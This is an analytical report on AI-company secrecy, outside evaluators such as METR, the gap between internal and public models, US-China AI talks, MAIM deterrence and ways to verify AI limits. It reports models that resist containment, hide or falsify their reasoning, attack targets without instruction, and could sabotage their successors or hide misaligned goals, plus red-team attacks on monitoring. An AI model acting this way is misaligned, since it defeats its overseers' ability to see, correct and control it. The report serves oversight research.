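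The unreleased models were important to METR's conclusion. In August Anthropic had suggested that its scores might have made a one-time jump because of new tools and testing methods. METR fitted both a one-time jump and a lasting acceleration to models up to Mythos 5, then used each to predict the scores of four later models. According to 新智元, the lasting acceleration did better in 81 per cent of statistical samples, with an error of 1.9 points, against 3.9 for the one-time jump. Three of the four later models were unreleased, so an outsider with only public products could not have run this test of whether the acceleration was lasting, which is the question a rival would most want answered.

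METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check much of the report. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it.

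The argument resembles the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between transparency and security. The best proof that a company has found a way to speed up AI research may be a description of how it did so, which would also help its competitors. This makes Anthropic's explanation plausible, but the same explanation would be just as convenient for a company that wanted to hide how fast it was moving.

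Anthropic's August risk report allows a rare comparison between what a company told the public and what it told an evaluator. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

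The factor mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, so a reader would have thought the threshold was further away than the company did.

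### Models that staff think nobody can safely release

Some models may never be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, and were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

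Part of the difficulty is that the companies are becoming less able to see how their own models reason. Researchers have long checked models by reading the reasoning they write out before an answer. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. A company whose model does this may be unable to tell outsiders what the model would do, even if it wants to.

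Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

The companies have disclosed that these models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and OpenAI published an unreleased model's solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Companies that want investors, customers and recruits have good reason to advertise such results. Other abilities have been revealed by accident. In an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI agents running on unreleased models went after targets nobody had told them to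 attack.

A rival can learn from these episodes that a strong model exists. They are less useful for judging whether the model can improve its successor, because they are a mix of successes that companies chose to publish and accidents they did not plan.

### Patel's argument that the gap will widen

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that the gap between internal and released models will grow without any plan to deceive, because companies will have more to lose and less to gain from releasing a model. Patel says that a company releasing a model has to build filters against misuse, prepare secure versions for its cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model in skills its own researchers do not need, such as making slides. If AI is rapidly improving AI, each week that staff spend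 on this work delays the next, much better model.

He also expects public hostility to make releasing models riskier. If every release threatens another group of workers, a company may fear that the next one will provoke the government, a risk it can avoid by keeping its research secret.

The income from a release matters less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. Patel, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), cites a leaked letter in which the investment firm Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. The firm also estimates that more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

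These figures show that internal use has become very important, but not that Anthropic needs its customers less. Training is expensive, and the company recently sold shares to the public, who will expect revenue. A company that withholds a model while a rival sells an equally good one also loses customers and gains little secrecy. The incentives Patel describes are strongest for a company with a long lead and enough money to stop selling its best models, and the two-month gap suggests that Anthropic had not reached that position by September. His forecast is about a later period, so the present gap cannot refute it.

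Patel's remedy amends a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would set the minimum at 90 days and require the model to be publicly available throughout. A week earlier, Brinton had similarly proposed that laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research.

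Patel argues that using a model to build its successor is more dangerous than releasing the model to the public. The model could insert hidden flaws into its successor or weaken the barriers meant to contain it. In Patel's view, if the company's monitoring cannot stop a member of the public from using the model to make a weapon, it cannot be trusted to catch sabotage inside the data centre either. Patel concludes that the company should have to take the smaller risk of release first.

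This is persuasive about safety in general, but the two kinds of monitoring differ more than he acknowledges. A company can watch a few thousand employees much more closely than millions of users, some of whom will try hard to defeat its safeguards. A model could therefore be unsafe to sell because of what users would do with it, even if it is no more likely than its predecessors to sabotage anything. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found the essay convincing, also doubts that a trouble-free public release would be much evidence that a model can safely build its successor.

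The rule would be very useful to a rival trying to judge progress, because it would stop the best model in internal use from getting far ahead of the best public one. But it has two weaknesses as a form of monitoring. First, Patel would let companies make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it for theirs. Outsiders would then be unable to test the ability that matters most. Second, the rule covers internal use, so somebody would have to check that staff were not secretly using a newer model.

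### Kokotajlo's case against training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to secrecy because it leaves too few people to notice mistakes. In AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the first company to build AGI will hide it for some months while using it to automate research. He expects its leaders to fear that disclosure would provoke a public backlash, spur competitors to race harder or lead the government to shut them down. He notes that officials hid the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding.

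Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy, and they would be in a hurry and under pressure to conclude that it was. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely approve a system whose goals differed from the ones they intended, and that the system might try to stop them from discovering the error. If the system did have the goals they intended, a tiny group would control a technology powerful enough to take over a government.

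He used to think openness made things worse by speeding up the race. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, much as Stalin learned more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If he is right, secrecy mainly keeps information from the public, and a rival loses less evidence than the pessimistic argument implies. But even good intelligence can go unused for a long time, as when Moscow had the MAUD report for almost a year before it resumed uranium research.

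Kokotajlo does not want companies to publish their weights, which terrorists could use. Once models reach a certain level, he would have each company publish its best internal scores, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it uses internally, and explain publicly why it thinks the public is safe. Employees could criticise that explanation without asking permission. Compared with Patel's rule, this would reveal more about research ability and would not require a company to sell a dangerous model. However, a company would find it harder to keep secrets from competitors with ten thousand people testing its models.

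He guessed that a capability typically existed for three to nine months before it was announced. Brinton's average for Anthropic in 2026 is a little shorter than that, but it counts from when most employees can use a model, and a small team may have had it for weeks by then.

### Evaluators inside the companies

While the companies published less about their methods, they also gave outside evaluators access to their models. The table draws mostly on METR's list of its own work.

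| Published | Company | What METR did | Result or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Reviewed a pilot report on whether Claude might sabotage its users or makers | Saw both redacted and unredacted drafts |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | One employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor internal AI agents | Found several new weaknesses |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research | Judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion |
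| May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Assessed their most capable internal models | Few important redactions |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Examined Mythos 5.1 before release | Ten working days of access; Anthropic could edit the summary |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Two outsiders, one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking its monitoring | Found a number of new weaknesses |
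| November 2026 | Anthropic | Spent eleven weeks studying how far AI speeds up research | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

METR's growing access to AI companies is strong evidence against the idea that they close off everything as capability rises. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a document, and within a year METR staff were working inside Anthropic. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competing companies gave METR their best internal models, along with the models' raw reasoning.

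The evaluator METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions, and for overlooking the possibility of a substantial speed-up at an earlier stage of automation. Anthropic then gave METR more access.

The pattern of redactions fits the pessimistic argument. Companies seem much more willing to reveal a model's faults than to reveal what is making the next one better. In the spring, when METR was studying whether models might misbehave, the companies removed little that affected its conclusions. In the autumn, when METR was studying how fast AI was improving AI, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR valued.

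Evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill. For its examination of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, nearly all of which it had to take on trust. During the longer study in the autumn, Anthropic could decline individual requests. Amodei acknowledged that the risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, have a similar limit. In a September essay arguing for evaluators who work inside the companies, he wrote, "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

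An evaluator with access to several companies is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company worried about espionage could cite the episode as a reason to share less.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also rely on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute.

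OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak described being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

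Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Either way, other employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will now probably say less.

The dismissals did not end METR's work with OpenAI, at least in public. Thirteen days later, METR published the results of its employee's three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's monitoring. Because that work was done before the dismissals, the report is weak evidence about how freely staff have talked since.

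### Competition, misuse, theft and safety

Companies give four main reasons for secrecy, and these have different implications for the claim that it rises near a breakthrough.

Competition explains the most. OpenAI gave it as the chief reason for the gaps in the GPT-4 report, and so did the staff who described DeepMind's delays. Both changes came when companies were competing for customers, and neither required anyone to believe that a decisive capability was close. But competition alone can produce the predicted pattern. A method that speeds up AI research becomes more valuable as AI does more of that research, so a company that only wants to protect its profits will guard the method more carefully.

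Fear of misuse explains the staged release of GPT-2 and some of the current caution about public access. A company that fears misuse has reason to withhold weights or restrict what a model will do, but little reason to hide how capable the model is. Moonshot filtered the training data and published the weights, which shows that a company can limit some misuse without secrecy.

The risk of theft gives AI companies a reason to guard weights and methods, and to divide staff into groups that know only part of the work. Kokotajlo expects these divisions to become stricter. That would make spying harder, but it would also leave fewer employees able to tell an evaluator or a journalist what the company had built.

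Concern about the safety of the models themselves is the newest reason for withholding them, and the one that depends most directly on capability. If the employees who spoke to Mills are right, their companies may withhold a model because they cannot control it. A rival would see only that releases had slowed, and could not easily tell whether the company had stopped out of fear or was advancing quickly in private.

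The dates moderately support the first part of the pessimistic argument. The acceleration METR measured began around October 2025, Amodei said in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was under way across the industry, and two months later Anthropic withheld the evidence about how it worked. But technical papers had become much less informative years earlier, mostly for commercial reasons, and Anthropic opened its records to METR during the acceleration, when the argument predicts it would close them.

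### What outsiders can and cannot learn

Companies no longer publish the size of the leading closed models, the data they learned from or the computation used to train them. The 2020 GPT-3 paper gave all three. According to 新智元, Anthropic also redacted a forecast of its next few months of scores, and the analysis around it, from METR's report. METR described what kinds of evidence were missing, but said readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

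Outsiders can now see some information that AI companies used to keep private. METR's plot gives the dates on which most Anthropic employees could first use each internal model, and the scores of models that Anthropic never sold. Anyone can use this data to calculate the internal-public gap, as Brinton did. No comparable series exists for OpenAI, Google or the Chinese companies, and Anthropic could decline to provide future data.

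## The United States and China: what each can see of the other's AI

Nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. By early December 2026 the United States and China had set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, but no known agreement limits what either country may develop. Although there is no restraint to monitor yet, the case can still show what each government could see of the other's AI if they agreed to limits.

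### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of July 2026. The Geneva talks had lapsed when the American administration changed.

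Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

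Neither government has explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

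The next round was due in November, alongside a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

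The official Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's reported remarks. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

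Even on Bessent's account, the agreement covers only how armies use AI, and each country remains free to build whatever it likes. The agreement would also be very hard to monitor, because a satellite would record the same missile launch whether an officer had approved it or a computer had started it alone.

The incident channel could be more useful, because it might prevent some false suspicion. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without instructions. If American agents did the same to a Chinese bank, a prompt call from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call, so the explanation would need supporting evidence, such as the company's logs. A call would also reveal to the rival what the caller's models could do, which is a reason to stay silent about the worst incidents. A lack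 of calls would therefore not be very reassuring.

In a Reuters article carried by ThePrint, Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, said that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring safety incidents would be an important starting point. That seems right, but jointly monitoring such incidents would reveal little about how close either side was to a decisive capability.

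### What China is closing

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not apply to technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

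If Beijing applies the exemptions generously, outsiders will lose little of their ability to test what Chinese models can do, but they could lose more of their knowledge of how Chinese companies build those models. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report followed a similar pattern.

Simplified licensing also gives the state a say in future open releases. At present, if a Chinese company stops publishing its weights, the most likely reason is commercial. Under the new rules, the reason might also be that an official refused a licence, either because the model was dangerous or because Beijing wanted something in trade talks. The end of open releases would therefore give foreign analysts weaker evidence of a secret breakthrough.

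Travel limits affect a different source of information. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By this year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), Beijing had reportedly stopped some senior AI engineers from travelling abroad because it feared Western companies would hire them. Leading researchers, executives and start-up founders now need the central government's permission even for short private trips. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, a Slovenian report from late September, says the restrictions have been extended to their spouses and children.

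General border rules that took effect on 15 September also allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that threaten industrial or technological security. A researcher who is unsure what counts as a technology export may say nothing to foreign colleagues.

Travelling scientists can tell a foreign government things that satellites cannot show. They talk at conferences about which methods failed, and some agree to become informants. A researcher whose children are at home is less likely to defect. Travel restrictions on Chinese researchers may be aimed mainly at keeping talent, but they would also make it harder for Washington to find out what Chinese laboratories were doing.

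The timing modestly supports the idea that secrecy rises near a breakthrough. The travel advice came just after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed the world how good its models were, and Beijing tightened the limits as AI improved. But the two governments were also fighting over trade and technology. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) notes that each had recently accused the other of stealing its technology. Beijing published the draft export controls a month before the Shenzhen meeting, so they may partly have been a bargaining move, as Iran's early cuts to inspection were.

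### What the United States is closing

Washington has concentrated on chips. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, was still the best chip China could buy with a licence.

American rules on the security of AI laboratories are much looser. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Like the Chinese draft, it exempted weights that were already public. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A California law passed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish an account of how they secure unreleased weights,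 but largely lets them decide how strong that security should be.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had called for something far stricter in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay about the race to superintelligence. He argued that American laboratories were in effect handing China their most important secrets. He worried that a rival could get a finished model by stealing its weights. He thought stolen research methods could be worth more at first, because they would let the rival train its own models with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

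Aschenbrenner wanted data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would undergo strict vetting and constant monitoring, work in rooms built for handling classified information, and know only their own part of the work. He thought companies could not do this without the government. One of his examples was Fermi's 1940 measurement of carbon. Keeping the result secret helped to leave German physicists with the wrong reactor moderator.

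The example is a good one, but both Szilard and Aschenbrenner want to keep secrets from an enemy in a race. Aschenbrenner expects no mutual restraint that secrecy could undermine. If the two governments did agree to hold back, some of his measures would hinder monitoring more than others. A company can secure its models' weights and still publish the models' test scores or let inspectors test them. Dividing staff into small groups would do more harm, because few employees could then tell an outsider much.

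No general order classifying the work of American AI companies is publicly known. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody writes it down, even if that person has never worked for the government. No comparable rule covers methods for automating AI research. American companies keep such methods secret voluntarily and can publish them if they choose.

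ThePrint reports that the US government reviews some advanced models before release but has not published the criteria. In the same article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that Chinese officials were concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Publishing the criteria might reassure them a little without revealing anything about how to build a model.

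### What stays in view

Both countries can still see a good deal of each other's AI industry, though this is probably easier for China. American companies announce their data centres, apply for building permits and report their spending to shareholders. Chinese companies disclose less, but more of them publish their models' weights.

| Evidence | What Washington can see of China | What Beijing can see of the United States | What it leaves out |
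|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | Satellite images, some procurement notices | Satellite images, permits, company announcements | What the computers are doing |
| Chips | Licensed sales, some smuggling cases | Company accounts and announced orders | Chinese-made chips; how efficiently anyone uses them |
| Public products | Test results and prices | Test results and prices | Better models in internal use |
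| Open weights | Full copies of many leading models | Full copies of some models, rarely the best | Training methods and unreleased successors |

Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro give Washington a useful minimum estimate of what Chinese companies can do. Washington would be unwise to assume that it is also the maximum, because no one has measured how far any Chinese company's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

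American chip controls can make China's computing power harder to monitor. A licensed export produces an order, a delivery and a named buyer, so the United States can count the chips it sells. It cannot count smuggled or Chinese-made chips this way. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If that industry catches up, Washington will find it harder to estimate how much computing power China has. The new limits on rented computers abroad could also make monitoring harder, by pushing Chinese training into data centres where no foreign company keeps the records. The controls may still be worth having because they slow China down.

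### The DeepSeek surprise

The United States had restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, so in January 2025 analysts who had been counting chips had reason to think that Chinese companies were well behind. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming, and published its weights. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, a one-day record for any company, as investors questioned whether AI would need so many chips.

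DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a type of chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or just under two months on a cluster of that size. A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

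where *N* is the number of the model's parameters that are active at any one time and *D* is the amount of text, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta had used more than eleven times as many for its largest Llama 3 model, and V3 beat that model on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. An analyst who judged the two companies by the computation they used would have ranked them the wrong way round.

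V3's training run would also have been almost impossible to spot by satellite. Its 2,048 chips would have drawn about 1.4 megawatts at full load. Including the other server hardware and cooling, the cluster would have needed only a few megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre.

However, the release was less of a surprise than the stock market's reaction suggested. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and the V3 report in December, so anyone who read Chinese laboratories' publications had several weeks' warning. The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only V3's final run, not the research before it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei argued that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and that its low cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs. He runs a competitor and favours export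 controls, but his argument about the trend is reasonable.

DeepSeek therefore misled people who watched hardware and ignored publications. This is more worrying now than it was in 2025, because both countries are starting to hide their methods. If a monitor knows exactly how many chips a rival has, but knows only that the rival's methods are between one and ten times as efficient as its own, the rival's project could be years behind or comfortably ahead.

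### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage any AI project that could give a rival permanent dominance. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to start such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think the great powers are already in roughly this position.

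The threat escalates in steps. A government begins by spying on the rival's project. If the project looks dangerous, it can secretly corrupt the training run. If that fails, it can openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and make their projects more transparent, so that nobody attacks an ordinary project by mistake.

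The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power would attack because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM depends much more on monitoring than nuclear deterrence does. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which nobody can miss, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, so it must recognise the danger while the project is still running.

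How sure would a government need to be? Let *x* be its estimate of the chance that a project is a breakout, meaning a dash for a decisive capability. Let *B* be what it would lose if the breakout succeeded, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, and *C* the cost of the sabotage, including any retaliation. Sabotage pays if

$$x > \frac{C}{sB}$$

Suppose that losing the race would do a government 100 units of harm. Launching a covert cyberattack would do it 4 units of harm and work half the time, so an attack is worthwhile once the government thinks the chance of a breakout is above 8 per cent. Bombing would do it 40 units of harm and work nine times in ten, so it is worthwhile only above 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but doubling the harm from losing would halve both thresholds, which is why a decisive capability is so dangerous here.

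### A cloud company buys chips

Suppose a Chinese cloud company expects Washington to tighten its export rules again. It buys 100,000 chips while it can, stores most of them in a warehouse, and starts building a large data centre with its own power station. It doesn't say who its customers will be, because its competitors would like to know. It also hires a few dozen AI researchers to help those customers.

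American analysts hear about the purchases and see the building. A secret project to automate AI research would need the same chips, electricity and staff. Suppose such a project would produce these signs 90 per cent of the time and a cloud company worried about export rules would produce them 45 per cent of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of 2. If the analysts initially put the chance of a breakout at 5 per cent, they should now raise it to just under 10 per cent.

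That is still a small chance, but it is above the 8 per cent at which covert sabotage becomes worthwhile. A government that reasoned correctly would attack, and in more than nine cases out of ten the target would be a cloud service.

The company's engineers then find malicious code in the cooling system. Beijing concludes that Washington is attacking ordinary Chinese businesses and tells the company to split its next cluster among several unmarked sites. American analysts will have less evidence next time. Mueller's observation that protection and reassurance conflict applies to cloud companies as well as armies.

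American policy would have helped create this false alarm. Each new round of chip controls gives honest companies another reason to stockpile, and stricter rules on renting computers abroad give them a reason to build at home. The incident channel might not help, because buying chips is not an incident and the September talks that produced the channel did not cover chip controls.

### The argument over what can be seen

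The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that poor observation can cause MAIM to fail in two ways. A government may miss a real breakthrough, particularly if it watches chips and data centres while the progress comes from better methods. Arnold gives DeepSeek as an example. A government may also mistake harmless work for a breakout and attack without cause. He warns that rivals will spy more aggressively to fill the gaps in what they know, and that the spying can itself cause a crisis.

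The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, raises a different objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). David Abecassis argues there that deterrence needs a red line that both sides understand. The red line that *Superintelligence Strategy* emphasizes most is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI carries out AI research without human help. MIRI considers this line too vague and too late. By the time a government was sure that a rival had crossed it, the rival might be improving its AI too quickly for sabotage to work. MIRI would prefer an earlier line that monitors can check.

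Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone approves of MAIM, so the useful question is how to make that situation safer. In their view, governments do not need perfect observation, because they can use spies and hackers as well as satellites, and large AI projects are hard to keep secret. They also think rivals can clarify red lines by discussing them, and that the most important red line is the full automation of AI research.

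This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM must miss breakthroughs like DeepSeek's. A foreign intelligence service that was reading DeepSeek's internal messages would have known about R1 long before the stock market reacted to it. But the answer depends on laboratories staying easy to penetrate. Aschenbrenner wants to end that, and China's travel limits make it less likely. Automation could weaken the answer further, because a project that once needed a thousand researchers, any of whom might talk, may need only a few dozen if AI does most of the work, as Kokotajlo expects.

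The reply does much less to prevent needless attacks. More spying would help a government tell the cloud company from a secret laboratory, but only if it found something that an honest company would almost never have. Otherwise the government would just collect more ambiguous signs, as the Admiralty did in 1909. Mistaken covert sabotage is a smaller error than a mistaken air raid, but its smaller consequences also make the error more common, because governments will act on weaker suspicion.

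Good information does not guarantee peace either. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 even though inspectors were still measuring Iran's enriched uranium. Under MAIM, accurate reports that a rival was about to automate its AI research would be a reason to attack. The threat of attack therefore gives the leading country more reason to keep its progress secret as it nears a breakthrough.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer the question of where to set red lines. Full automation of AI research is more definite than "dangerous AI", and the new dialogue gives Washington and Beijing somewhere to discuss it, though neither has said that it intends to. MIRI's objection about timing remains. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could estimate only roughly how much faster the company was improving its models. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge a similar question with less access and no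 right to ask for more. MIRI's proposal to draw the line earlier is therefore safer, provided that inspectors can measure what it limits and that both governments would accept it before either felt threatened.

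## Proposals to verify AI limits without exposing secrets

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would need evidence about the other that would still be available after companies stopped publishing and researchers stopped travelling. Most proposals focus on chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and few companies can make them. A better training method would be harder to track, since its description may fit on one page.

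*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates declared from undeclared computing. When a country declares a training run, the other side must check that the model came from the training described and that it meets the agreed rules. It must also check that nothing is missing from the declarations, by accounting for all chip time in known data centres and looking for hidden ones.

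### Mechanisms and their readiness

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of monitoring, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network cables that connect them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. The first three rows of the table come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

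| Mechanism | What it shows | What else it could reveal | If publication stops | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips | How many chips a declared site holds | The country's computing capacity | Still works | Could start now, given access |
| Chips report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Little | Still works | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently share a large training run | Little, as inspectors see no code | Still works | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
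| Security features in chips | Which code and model a chip ran | Code and data, if the chip is insecure | Still works | Partly on sale, but not secure enough for a treaty |
| Network taps | What passed in and out of a group of chips | Methods and customers' data, if the protections fail | Still works | Many parts exist, but no complete system |
| Power meters, with samples of work re-run | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Work schedules and breakdowns; code and data during the re-run | Still works | Has unsolved technical problems |
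| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Whatever staff disclose | Works less well if staff know only their own part | Could start now |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Trade secrets that slip out | Works less well if staff know only their own part | Could start now |
| Intelligence services | Potentially anything | Potentially anything | Still works, with fewer leads | In use |

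Most of these mechanisms require a rival to cooperate, though none requires it to publish. A government that expects its rival to become more secretive therefore has reason to get the equipment installed early.

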